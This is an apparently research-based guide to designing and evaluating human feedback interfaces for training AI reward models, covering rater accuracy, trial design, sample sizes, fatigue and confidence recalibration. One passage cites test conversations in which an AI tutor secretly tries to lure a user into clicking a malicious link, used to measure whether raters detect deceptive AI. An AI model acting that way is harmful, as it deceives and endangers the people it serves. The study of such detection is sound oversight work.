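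Inconsistency also affected the overall verdicts. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, because removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, and people who rate nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they think carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

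Consistency tests are still useful for comparing interfaces. The simplest is to show raters some of the same items again after a delay. Inconsistent answers can still reflect a weak preference. A rater who favors answer A 75% of the time, independently on each occasion, will make the same choice twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The developer can also swap the positions of the two answers, or reword a question without changing its meaning. If choices depend on the position or wording, the interface is affecting them in ways unrelated to the rater's values.

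Raters can pass all these tests and still answer a different question from the one the developer intended. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean comforting. To find this out, the developer has to ask raters how they understand the criteria or check whether groups of raters respond differently to the same items.

Comparing raters with each other doesn't solve the problem either, because their agreement can come from a shared mistake as well as from shared values. When raters disagree about a joke, each may be reporting a stable opinion, and an interface that brought them into agreement might only hide the difference.

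A developer can instead compare raters' quick judgments with the judgments the same raters make after reflection. Raters would first use the interface, then return to some items with more time, the full text and the best arguments on each side. The better interface would be the one where raters' quick choices more often match their considered ones. Each rater's considered view is the reference for that rater, so raters don't have to agree with one another. But raters may stick to their first choice out of habit, and one-sided arguments could sway them. They should therefore make the second judgment on a neutral screen that doesn't show the first, with the same materials whichever interface they used before.

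## How to design a trial of a feedback interface

Even with good reference answers, a trial of an interface needs care, because the interface can help on some items and harm on others, and its effect can change as raters gain experience. Researchers at Google DeepMind found both effects in a series of fact-checking experiments.

### Ten versions of a fact-checking task

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked crowdworkers to judge the accuracy of single sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. The reference answer for each sentence was the majority verdict of three people from a separate group trained in fact-checking.

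They also built an AI fact-checker that broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that produced this verdict.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed sending these 280 sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest. They then tested whether seeing parts of the AI's work would help people judge the 280.

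Ten separate groups took part, with about 72 raters in each. One group had no help, and the others saw anything from a bare list of search results to everything the AI had produced. The table shows accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups:

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
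| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy. A caption in the paper gives accuracy without help as 69.3%, but the 67.3% in the statistical appendix fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. Search results alone (68.7%) and a pair of opposing arguments (64.9%) made little difference. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than they would have alone. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a genuine quotation can still be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

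Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a further test, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their judgments right. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still significantly less accurate on the cases it got wrong than raters who worked alone and were offered the same bonus.

### When advice is worth showing

Suppose raters are right 70% of the time without a tool. With it, they are right 85% of the time when its advice is right and 40% of the time when its advice is wrong. If the advice is right on a share *q* of items, the earlier formula for overall accuracy gives 0.85*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*), which exceeds 70% only if *q* is more than two-thirds. More generally, a tool pays if

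*q* > loss / (gain + loss),

where the gain is how much it raises accuracy when the advice is right, and the loss is how much it lowers accuracy when the advice is wrong. Here the gain is 15 points and the loss is 30.

| Advice that is right | Raters alone | Raters with the tool | Following all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 67% | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| 70% | 70% | 71.5% | 70% |
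| 80% | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| 90% | 70% | 80.5% | 90% |

The last column matters because a company could also accept all the advice and pay no raters. In this example, raters with the tool do better than both raters alone and the AI alone only if the advice is right between 67% and 73% of the time. A trial should therefore report the accuracy of the advice.

In the DeepMind trial, the display with reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. The AI therefore had to be right on roughly 53% of the sentences for the display to help overall. It was right on 60.5%, which explains why overall accuracy was slightly higher than with no help. If the company had chosen a set of sentences on which the AI was right only half the time, the same display would have lowered raters' accuracy.

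*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested another kind of help on exam questions, fact-finding, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Raters saw the two most likely answers according to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. On 122 items where the model had low confidence, individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

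| | Without help | With two suggested answers | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Model wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, since 61% of the raters' answers still matched an AI suggestion when the model was wrong. But raters were no less accurate on these items than people without help, so they did not over-rely on the AI in the sense of doing worse with it. It is also unclear how much the two gains differ. Only one is statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the difference between them is. Calculated from the published intervals, the difference is about 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 26. A developer who wants to know whether a tool helps less when it is wrong should test that difference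 directly and plan for enough items where the tool is right and enough where it is wrong.

### Making the comparison fair

Random assignment is the best protection against a misleading comparison. If raters choose their own interface, the more skilled ones may prefer the new one and make it look better than it is. The interfaces should also run during the same period, because raters and working conditions change.

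In the DeepMind experiments, Jain and colleagues found that quotations helped raters, then collected more judgments with them and combined the majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences. Accuracy over the full set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when raters worked without help. But the judgments without help came from an earlier round, and some raters had since gained experience. When the researchers later ran both conditions in the same round, accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without help. The earlier two-point gain may have come mostly from practice.

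The developer should also choose the main outcome and the main comparison before seeing the results. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with none. If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). This is only a rough guide because the tests shared a comparison group, but the result for quotations (p = 0.023) would not have passed a strict correction for nine tests. The quotation result is a good reason to run a second trial with just two conditions.

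The main outcome in a trial of a feedback interface should be accuracy. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) had 293 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI. Some designs took into account whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right about each case. With these designs, people relied on the AI more appropriately, especially when it was wrong, and made better decisions. But their answers to most survey questions about their perceptions and experience did not differ significantly. A developer who had only the survey could have concluded that the designs made no difference.

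The trial's designers also need to make smaller decisions in advance, such as how to count skipped items. Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as incorrect. That makes sense if a company needs a verdict on every sentence, but it penalizes an interface that helps raters recognize what they don't know. If the company can send skipped items to an expert, it should report how often raters skip and how accurate they are on the items they answer.

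Raters should be able to work out the reference answers only from the item itself. In one set of science questions that Xu and colleagues used, the correct answer was always the first option. They doubt that this made much difference, but a rater who noticed could have scored well without reading the questions. Shuffling the options prevents this. Their raters could also search the web, where answers to published test questions may be available. Newly written questions and items from a company's own records avoid that problem.

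The items should resemble the work raters will do, because an interface can fail completely on one kind of item and still look acceptable on average. In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, raters helped with those it was unsure of, and the model combined the answers. This raised majority-vote accuracy on low-confidence fact-finding questions from 45% to 55%. But the method gave the wrong answer on all 17 conversations where raters had to judge whether an AI was acting suspiciously. In one of these, an AI tutor secretly tried to get someone to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously.

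If serious errors are rare in ordinary work, a random sample may contain too few to measure how well raters judge them. The developer can include extra items with serious errors, report accuracy on them separately, and weight the overall results to match how often such errors normally occur. Suppose 5% of a company's answers contain a serious error, but 50% of the trial items do. If raters are right on 60% of the items with serious errors and 90% of the others, their accuracy is 75% in the trial but would be 88.5% in ordinary work.

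The report should also include time per judgment, because the developer could spend the same money on more raters instead. Every form of help in the DeepMind trial made raters slower, and those who saw only search results took longest. Combining several raters' verdicts on each sentence, without any AI help, had raised accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 80.6%. If a new interface doubles the time per judgment, the fair comparison may be between one rater using it and two using the old one. But extra raters only help with errors that they don't all make, so the developer also has to measure how often raters make the same errors.

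### Repeating the trial with experienced raters

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of their trial with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. Their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. On the 280 hard sentences, it rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above the earlier group's accuracy with quotations. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those without help.

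One explanation is that practiced raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations added little, while its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. But the researchers didn't assign practice at random. Less skilled raters may have left the pool, and people could take part in more than one condition, so some had probably seen the AI's help before. Chance may also have exaggerated the benefit of quotations in the first trial.

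A developer could test the effect of practice more directly by keeping each rater on one randomly assigned interface for several weeks and comparing accuracy in the first and last weeks. Raters who quit would still be a problem, especially if more quit with one interface than with the other. The developer should report how many raters quit in each group and compare their first-week accuracy with that of the raters who stay.

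Which raters to recruit depends on how experienced the company's usual raters are. A trial with newcomers is a good guide for a company whose raters mostly stay a few days. But if most of a company's judgments come from people who have done the job for a year, the same trial could lead it to adopt help that those raters don't need, or that makes their judgments worse.

### The same raters or different raters

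In a between-rater design, each person uses only one interface, so their answers can't be influenced by having used another. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) divided 360 people among six ways of giving an opinion, such as rating one item, choosing between two or ranking several.

In a within-rater design, each person uses both interfaces. Differences in skill between people largely cancel out, because a careful rater is careful on both screens. Shi and colleagues tested DxHF this way, and varied which interface came first so that practice and fatigue would affect both equally.

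The disadvantage is that using one interface can change how people use the other. After DxHF has shown someone two answers as lists of short claims, they may start looking for separate claims in the ordinary interface too, which would make the interfaces seem more alike than they are. Varying the order doesn't remove this problem, but it lets the developer check for it by looking only at results from the interface each person used first. If the difference between interfaces is much larger in those results than in the full results, the within-rater estimate is probably too small.

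A within-rater design, in which each rater uses both interfaces, makes sense for a change in layout that stops affecting raters once it is removed. A between-rater design is safer for tools that teach raters something and for questions about practice. In either design, no rater should see the same item twice, since they may remember their first answer. For a within-rater trial, the developer can split the items into two sets and swap which set goes with which interface for half of the raters.

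### Mixed-effects logistic regression

The simplest analysis compares the share of judgments that are correct under each interface. But 20 judgments from one rater provide less information than one judgment from each of 20 raters, because a poor rater makes many of the mistakes. Judgments about the same item are also related, since many raters misjudge a hard item. Ignoring these relationships makes the result look more certain than it is.

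The analysis that Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used is mixed-effects logistic regression. It works with odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A rater with a 62% chance of being right has odds of 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. If *p* is the chance that a particular rater judges a particular item correctly, a basic version of the model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *new* + *rater* + *item*,

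where *new* is 1 for the new interface and 0 for the old one. The term *b*₀ sets the general level of accuracy, and *b*₁ is the effect of the new interface, which is what the developer wants to know. The *rater* term is positive for people who are better than average and negative for people who are worse. The *item* term is positive for easy items and negative for hard ones. "Mixed" means that the model combines effects that are the same for everyone with effects that vary from one rater or item to another.

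For quotations, Jain and colleagues estimated *b*₁ at 0.308. The odds ratio is *e* raised to that power, or 1.36, so the odds of a correct judgment were 36% higher with quotations. The gain in accuracy is smaller. Raising odds of 2.06 by 36% takes accuracy from 67.3% to about 74%, close to the 73.3% in the trial.

The developer can estimate the interface's effect separately for right and wrong advice by adding a term for whether the AI was right and another for the combination of that with the interface. The developer can then use the combination term to test whether the two effects differ, although it compares them as odds ratios rather than percentage points.

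The conclusions a model supports also depend on which random terms it includes. In their main comparison of the ten groups, Jain and colleagues included a random term for raters but none for sentences, so the result is better evidence about other raters than about other sentences. Xu and colleagues included terms for raters, items and the source of each item. If an interface helps some raters much more than others, the model should also let the interface's effect vary between raters. Otherwise, the developer may be too confident about how well it will work for new raters.

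### How many judgments are enough

Suppose the old interface gives 62% accuracy and the developer wants to detect a rise to 67%, about the size of the gain that Shi and colleagues found. Suppose also that the developer wants an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the rise is real, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For independent judgments, the number needed with each interface is

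*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With *p*₁ = 0.62 and *p*₂ = 0.67, *n* is about 1,430. The formula squares the difference, so detecting a rise of only 2.5 points takes about 5,800 judgments per interface.

These figures assume that each judgment comes from a different person. If each rater gives *m* judgments, the developer has to multiply *n* by

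1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the intra-rater correlation, a measure of how similar one person's judgments are in being right or wrong. With ρ = 0.05, raters' true accuracy varies around the average with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If each rater gives 20 judgments, the multiplier is 1.95, so the trial needs about 2,800 judgments per interface, or 140 raters for each.

| Judgments per rater | Raters per interface | Judgments per interface |
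|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,430 | 1,430 |
| 5 | 340 | 1,700 |
| 20 | 140 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 85 | 8,500 |

Asking each rater for more judgments soon stops helping. Going from 20 judgments per rater to 100 triples the total number of judgments but reduces the number of raters needed only from 140 to 85. The trial needs more than 70 raters per interface to average out differences in skill, however many judgments each rater gives.

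A within-rater design, in which each person uses both screens, needs fewer people. If the interface helps everyone about equally, differences in skill cancel out and the multiplier becomes 1 − ρ. With 20 judgments per rater on each screen, about 68 raters would then be enough in total, rather than 280. Each rater would do twice as much work, and the trial would need more raters if some people benefit more than others.

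The number of items also matters. Suppose an interface raises accuracy by five points on average, but the effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 points. With ten randomly chosen items, the number in the DxHF trial, the average effect would have a standard error of 4.7 points (15/√10) even if thousands of people judged each item. That is nearly as large as the effect. With 200 items, the standard error would be about 1 point.

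It is safer to plan a trial around the smallest improvement that would justify switching interfaces than around the improvement an earlier study found. Xu and colleagues relied on an earlier result when they tested whether combining human and AI judgments would beat the AI alone. They ran 2,000 simulated trials at each of several sizes, using the effect that Jain and colleagues had found, and concluded that they needed 1,500 items. But the combination beat the AI by only 0.4 percentage points, and they estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. In a study with a 5% false-alarm rate, researchers would find a difference almost as often if there were none.

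Surveys of preference need far fewer people than tests of accuracy. If 16 of 20 raters prefer a new tool, the result is statistically significant, because a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.2% of the time if people chose at random. If the same 20 people also judged 20 items on each screen, then under the assumptions above, the developer could reliably detect a difference in accuracy only if it was about nine points or more. A small pilot can therefore produce a convincing result for preference and an inconclusive one for accuracy, which helps explain why surveys are appealing.

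### Testing the trained model

Companies collect judgments mainly to train models, so another test is to train a reward model on each interface's data and see which model more often gives the correct answer the higher score. The developer should test the models on held-out items, which were not used in training.

The result can favor a different screen than the raters' accuracy does, because training averages out random errors but reproduces systematic ones. In the invented example below, half of the pairs contain two equally polished answers. In a quarter, only the correct answer is polished, and in the remaining quarter, only the incorrect one is. Raters using the first screen ignore polish but make many random mistakes. Those using the second screen are better at recognizing correct answers but are swayed by polish.

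| | First screen | Second screen |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' accuracy, equally polished answers | 70% | 82% |
| Raters' accuracy, only the correct answer polished | 70% | 97% |
| Raters' accuracy, only the incorrect answer polished | 70% | 38% |
| Raters' accuracy overall | 70% | 75% |
| Pairs in which the reward model scores the correct answer higher | 100% | 75% |

The second screen makes raters more accurate but produces a worse reward model, which ranks polished incorrect answers above plain correct ones. The example assumes that both reward models can fully detect whether an answer is correct and whether it is polished. Real reward models can do this only partly, so in practice neither would score 100%.

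Some studies have trained models on data from different interfaces, though mostly on tasks far from judging text. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People watched two short clips of the vehicle's route and chose the better one. The researchers learned a reward function from each group's choices. Because they knew the true scoring rules, they could test whether a vehicle that followed the learned function would score well.

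People can reasonably compare the clips by the points scored in each or by how good the vehicle's decisions were. These criteria can conflict, since a vehicle that stops for nearby coins may have more points when the clip ends, even though one driving straight toward the goal has made better decisions. In one experiment, one group saw the points for each clip and another saw a measure of how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones. Each group's choices followed the measure it saw more closely than a control group's did, and the reward functions learned from those choices generally led to near-perfect play more often.

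A real interface can't display the true score, because a developer who already knew it wouldn't need raters. So the researchers also trained people to use one of the two criteria, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training changed people's choices as intended, but only training on the quality of decisions led to better reward functions. Training on points led to comparatively poor ones. Raters who follow instructions more closely therefore don't necessarily provide better training data.

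Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had ten experts give feedback on an AI agent's behavior both by comparing two examples at a time and by comparing whole groups. Agents trained on the group comparisons earned an average true reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained on pairs, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone had 21 minutes with each interface, so the result reflects both the quality of the judgments and the number made in that time. To measure quality alone, a developer would train on the same number of judgments from each interface.

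The closest example to everyday AI products is an Apple study, *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), in which 21 professional designers gave feedback on AI-generated web pages. The designers chose the better of two pages, wrote comments, sketched on the page or edited it directly. The researchers turned this feedback into pairs of better and worse pages, which they used to train models that write code for web pages. People judging the results preferred pages from models trained on sketches and edits to those from models trained on simple choices.

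This doesn't show that sketching or editing made the designers' judgments more accurate, because an edit gives the model an improved page to imitate, which a choice between two flawed pages doesn't. The final comparison also relied on people's preferences. That is reasonable for design, which often has no correct answer, but judges of factual text could be swayed by polish, as raters can be, and favor the worse model.

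None of these three studies compared reward models for factual text against reference answers. A developer could do so by randomly dividing a large set of answer pairs between two interfaces, collecting the same number of judgments with each, and training the same kind of reward model on each set. Training results vary by chance, so the developer should repeat the training several times with different random samples of raters and items. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did something similar. They split each group's choices into training sets in ten random ways and counted how many sets led to near-perfect play.

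The held-out set has to be large too. Suppose one reward model ranks 72% of pairs correctly, another ranks 75% correctly, and they disagree on 15% of pairs. Detecting that difference in accuracy with 80% power takes about 1,300 held-out pairs. The set should include many pairs in which the incorrect answer is more polished, with results reported separately for them, because a bias toward polish would show up there.

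## What rater reports can be used for

An interface that raters dislike may do well in a trial and badly in everyday use. The main DxHF trial took each person about 30 minutes, and Shi and colleagues excluded people who answered in under ten seconds, so the trial could not show what happens when tired raters start to rush. Suppose a new interface makes raters five points more accurate than the old one at first, but tires them so much that this advantage shrinks by a point a week. The advantage would be gone after five weeks, and a one-day trial would miss the decline. Raters may feel the strain before it affects their answers, which is a good reason to ask them about it.

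### Fatigue and careless answers

Long hours can make raters less accurate. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A Study on the Impact of Fatigue on Human Raters*, compared four work schedules for 72 raters of spoken answers in an English test. The raters scored about 14,000 recordings, 5,446 of which already had a "true" score. Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or sessions got more done on average and were more accurate and consistent. Those who worked six hours in three two-hour sessions were the most accurate.

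Quality can also decline over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, this means a pair of students chose the same label for about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. Two of the students also increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which can be a sign of inattention.

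The cause of the decline is uncertain. The students sped up, but mostly before their agreement fell. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. Later batches coincided with deadlines and exams, when the students spread the work over more days, so outside pressure may have mattered as much as tedium. The study also measured reliability rather than accuracy.

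Some raters themselves link tedium to carelessness. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people rate AI-written texts, five using each of four methods. Comparing texts in pairs took about 61 minutes on average, while scoring each text separately took 26. Three of the five people who compared pairs found it tedious or exhausting, and some resorted to skimming.

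If careless errors were random, more ratings could make up for them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the errors may be systematic. Raters who work under the same stressful conditions might change their preferences in the same direction, for example toward replies that offer quick and intense emotional validation. This is still a hypothesis, and the researchers acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who compare answers.

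### Raters who leave and tools they ignore

Annotation quality can stay stable over months of work. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analyzed about nine million image annotations that crowdworkers produced over periods of three to nine months. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, each requiring several annotations, accuracy barely changed between their first tasks and their last. It went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's answers.

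These crowdworkers could stop whenever they liked, whereas the English-test raters had set shifts, so tired crowdworkers may have taken a break or quit instead of working badly. Only about 10% were still working on the tasks in the final week, and the accuracy figures leave out anyone who quit before completing 100 tasks. Describing a picture is also easier than comparing two long answers.

In a further experiment with 1,134 crowdworkers, Hata and colleagues randomly varied the standard that work had to meet to be accepted. Workers did not improve to meet a higher standard, but those who fell short of it often left. Dropout can therefore change a group's accuracy even when no individual's accuracy changes. Here it removed weaker workers, but an unpleasant interface might drive away careful ones. Suppose half of a company's raters are right 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average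 of 70%. If half of the better raters quit, the average falls to about 67%. A developer could get early warning of this by looking separately at the most accurate raters' answers to a satisfaction survey.

Raters who dislike a tool can also keep working without using it. DxHF's list of claims appears only when a rater clicks a "decompose" button. If raters clicked it for 30% of their judgments, the average gain of 4.7 points would shrink to about 1.4, assuming the tool helps equally on all items. The loss would be smaller if they used it mainly for the complicated questions where they need help. A developer can log the clicks and ask raters who never use the tool why they avoid it.

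### Raters' welfare

Comfort also matters for the raters' own sake, especially when they review disturbing material. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 content moderators working for international contractors and studied a smaller group in the United States. In both samples, about 26% had symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% had symptoms suggesting depression. The US moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder as a comparison group of data labelers and technical-support workers, but that ratio is very uncertain because the two US groups totaled only 45 people.

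Moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellness had more symptoms of depression, though depression can also make a workplace seem worse. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure, a supportive team culture, and interface features that reduce intrusive memories. A feature that makes images less vivid might also hide a detail the rater needs. Developers should therefore test its effect on accuracy, though a small loss may be worth accepting.

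Many people who rate AI outputs face similar risks with less support. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), people get more of the complex and sensitive material as companies automate routine labeling. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that crowdworkers are less likely than employed moderators to have access to mental health services, and often get little or no warning of what they will see. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes red-teamers, who repeatedly provoke AI models into producing harmful outputs and document the results. They often have to keep their findings confidential, which may make it harder to talk about the work.

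Raters' reports are direct evidence of distress, because here the developer wants to know how they feel. Raters may hide distress if they fear losing work, so the developer should keep these answers confidential and separate from performance assessments.

### Recalibrating confidence in single judgments

Reports about accuracy are more useful when they concern a specific piece of work. Satisfaction ratings correlated better with performance when testers asked after each task than when they asked at the end, and a rater's confidence in a single item can help identify doubtful judgments. But the developer first has to check how well stated confidence predicts accuracy.

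One way to do this is isotonic regression. The developer takes judgments with reference answers and looks for a function *g* that turns each stated confidence *f*ᵢ into a better estimate of the chance that the judgment is correct. As before, *o*ᵢ is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for an incorrect one. The method chooses the *g* that minimizes

Σ (*o*ᵢ − *g*(*f*ᵢ))²,

on the condition that *g* never falls as stated confidence rises. In practice, the developer calculates the share of correct judgments at each confidence level. If a higher level has a lower share than the one before it, the developer merges the two and uses their combined share, and repeats this until the shares no longer fall.

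Here is an invented example with 500 judgments:

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Correct | Share correct | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 26 | 52% | 52% |
| 60% | 50 | 32 | 64% | 60% |
| 70% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 60% |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 100 | 76 | 76% | 76% |
| 100% | 100 | 88 | 88% | 88% |

Raters were correct less often at 70% confidence than at 60%, so the method merges those levels. Of the 150 judgments in the merged level, 90 (60%) were correct.

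The developer could now send the 200 judgments with a recalibrated confidence of 60% or less to a second rater. These are 40% of the judgments but contain 56% of the errors (84 of 150). If the second rater is a specialist who gets 80% of these items right, overall accuracy rises from 70% to about 79%. Sending the same specialist 200 randomly chosen judgments would raise it to only 74%, or somewhat more if the specialist does better on easier items. A second rater no more skilled than the first would probably find the same items hard, so using the second rater's judgments instead would improve accuracy little. The developer could still use disagreements between the two raters to identify items that need a specialist.

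Xu and colleagues recalibrated the confidence ratings from their trial using isotonic regression, which they fitted on 40% of the items and tested on the rest. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 15.8 to 3.8 percentage points, and the Brier score improved from 0.253 to 0.222. Accuracy stayed at 49.9%, because recalibration doesn't change anyone's answers. The original Brier score was slightly worse than the 0.25 that raters would have got by always saying 50%, so their confidence was of little use until the researchers corrected it.

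### What recalibration can't fix

Recalibration works only while the items and the AI model resemble those in the reference set. If a new model makes more convincing mistakes, perhaps only 60% of judgments made with 90% confidence will be correct, but the old table will still give 76%. Raters may also change how they report confidence, such as if they learn that reporting low confidence leads to extra checks or less pay. The developer therefore needs new reference answers regularly, and whenever the model or the type of question changes.

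The method also can't add information that stated confidence lacks. On the deception tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the AI's own confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Recalibrating it can at best give every answer about the same value.

Errors made with full confidence are the hardest to find. In the example, 12 of the 100 judgments made with 100% confidence are wrong, and recalibration lowers the confidence of all 100 to 88% without showing which 12 are wrong. If the developer rechecks only low-confidence judgments, these errors will end up in the training data. Rechecking a random sample of the most confident judgments at least shows how frequent such errors are and whether they have something in common.

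### Comments that locate faults

Accuracy scores can show that an interface fails, but they seldom show why. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues looked for usability problems in the same sessions that Popp and colleagues studied. Most participants had trouble finding the instructions and definitions. The definitions of criteria such as "honesty" were behind a small icon and appeared only after a delay when someone held the pointer over it. Clicking the icon sent the person to the top of the page.

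In the interviews, Popp and colleagues also found that 45% of participants had difficulty judging whether a text was honest, partly because they thought honesty depended on the author's intentions. Participants were also unsure whether to compare the AI's text with the source document or with the question it was meant to answer. Either problem with the question could lower accuracy as much as a hidden definition, but a developer would have to fix each one differently.

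Mertsiotaki and colleagues redesigned one version of the interface. They added an introductory page and definitions that opened with a click, and kept the texts in view while people scrolled. Of five new participants, three used the definitions without help, but two still struggled to find them. One participant had trouble finding the right answer option after the scale's labels scrolled out of sight, which could lead someone to record a judgment they didn't intend.

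The new participants took 16 minutes longer on average, mostly because they wrote more comments. The researchers suggest that these participants also thought more carefully and rated more accurately, since agreement between raters rose from 0.965 to 0.975, where 1 is perfect. That is a tiny change between two groups of five, though, and there were no reference answers to check accuracy against. The comments and interviews are good evidence of what to fix, but a trial is still needed to test the effect on accuracy.

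How developers ask for comments affects how much they learn. In the original study, participants filled in 18.3% of the optional comment boxes. When the redesigned version asked how they had reached their decisions, the average participant wrote 177 words instead of 52. Popp and colleagues learned more from spoken feedback than from written comments. Interviews are safer after the task, because thinking aloud during it can change which design people prefer.

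Raters can't report faults they haven't noticed, but usability specialists may spot some of them by inspecting the screen. Calo and colleagues (2025) describe an inspection of four interfaces from past evaluations of language software and the several design recommendations it led to.

### When raters' opinions and accuracy differ

A developer who has both a satisfaction survey and a trial of accuracy can combine them as follows:

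| New interface, compared with the old one | What to do | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and more accurate | Adopt it | Whether the gain lasts as raters and models change |
| Liked and less accurate | Keep the old one | Which feature raters like, and whether a version without the harmful part would work |
| Disliked and more accurate | Try it for several weeks, with shorter sessions or better pay if needed | Whether raters tire, quit or avoid it, and which complaints a redesign could fix |
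| Disliked and less accurate | Drop it | Whether comments point to a single fault that is cheap to fix |

In the invented trial, raters like the Summary interface but are less accurate with it. If they like it because it saves reading, the developer could highlight key passages in the full answers instead of summarizing them, then test accuracy again. If raters dislike an interface but are more accurate with it, the developer should be careful not to remove the part that helps. For example, raters might complain about having to open the source document, even though reading it lets them catch mistakes.

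When raters are about equally accurate with two interfaces, the developer should choose the one they prefer. But a trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that accuracy is equal. The developer should decide beforehand how much accuracy they would give up for a more comfortable interface, perhaps two points, or more if it spares raters distress. With a two-point limit, if the 95% confidence interval for the preferred interface runs from 1.6 points worse to 0.6 points better, any loss is probably acceptable. If it runs from six points worse to five points better, the developer needs more data before choosing based on preference.
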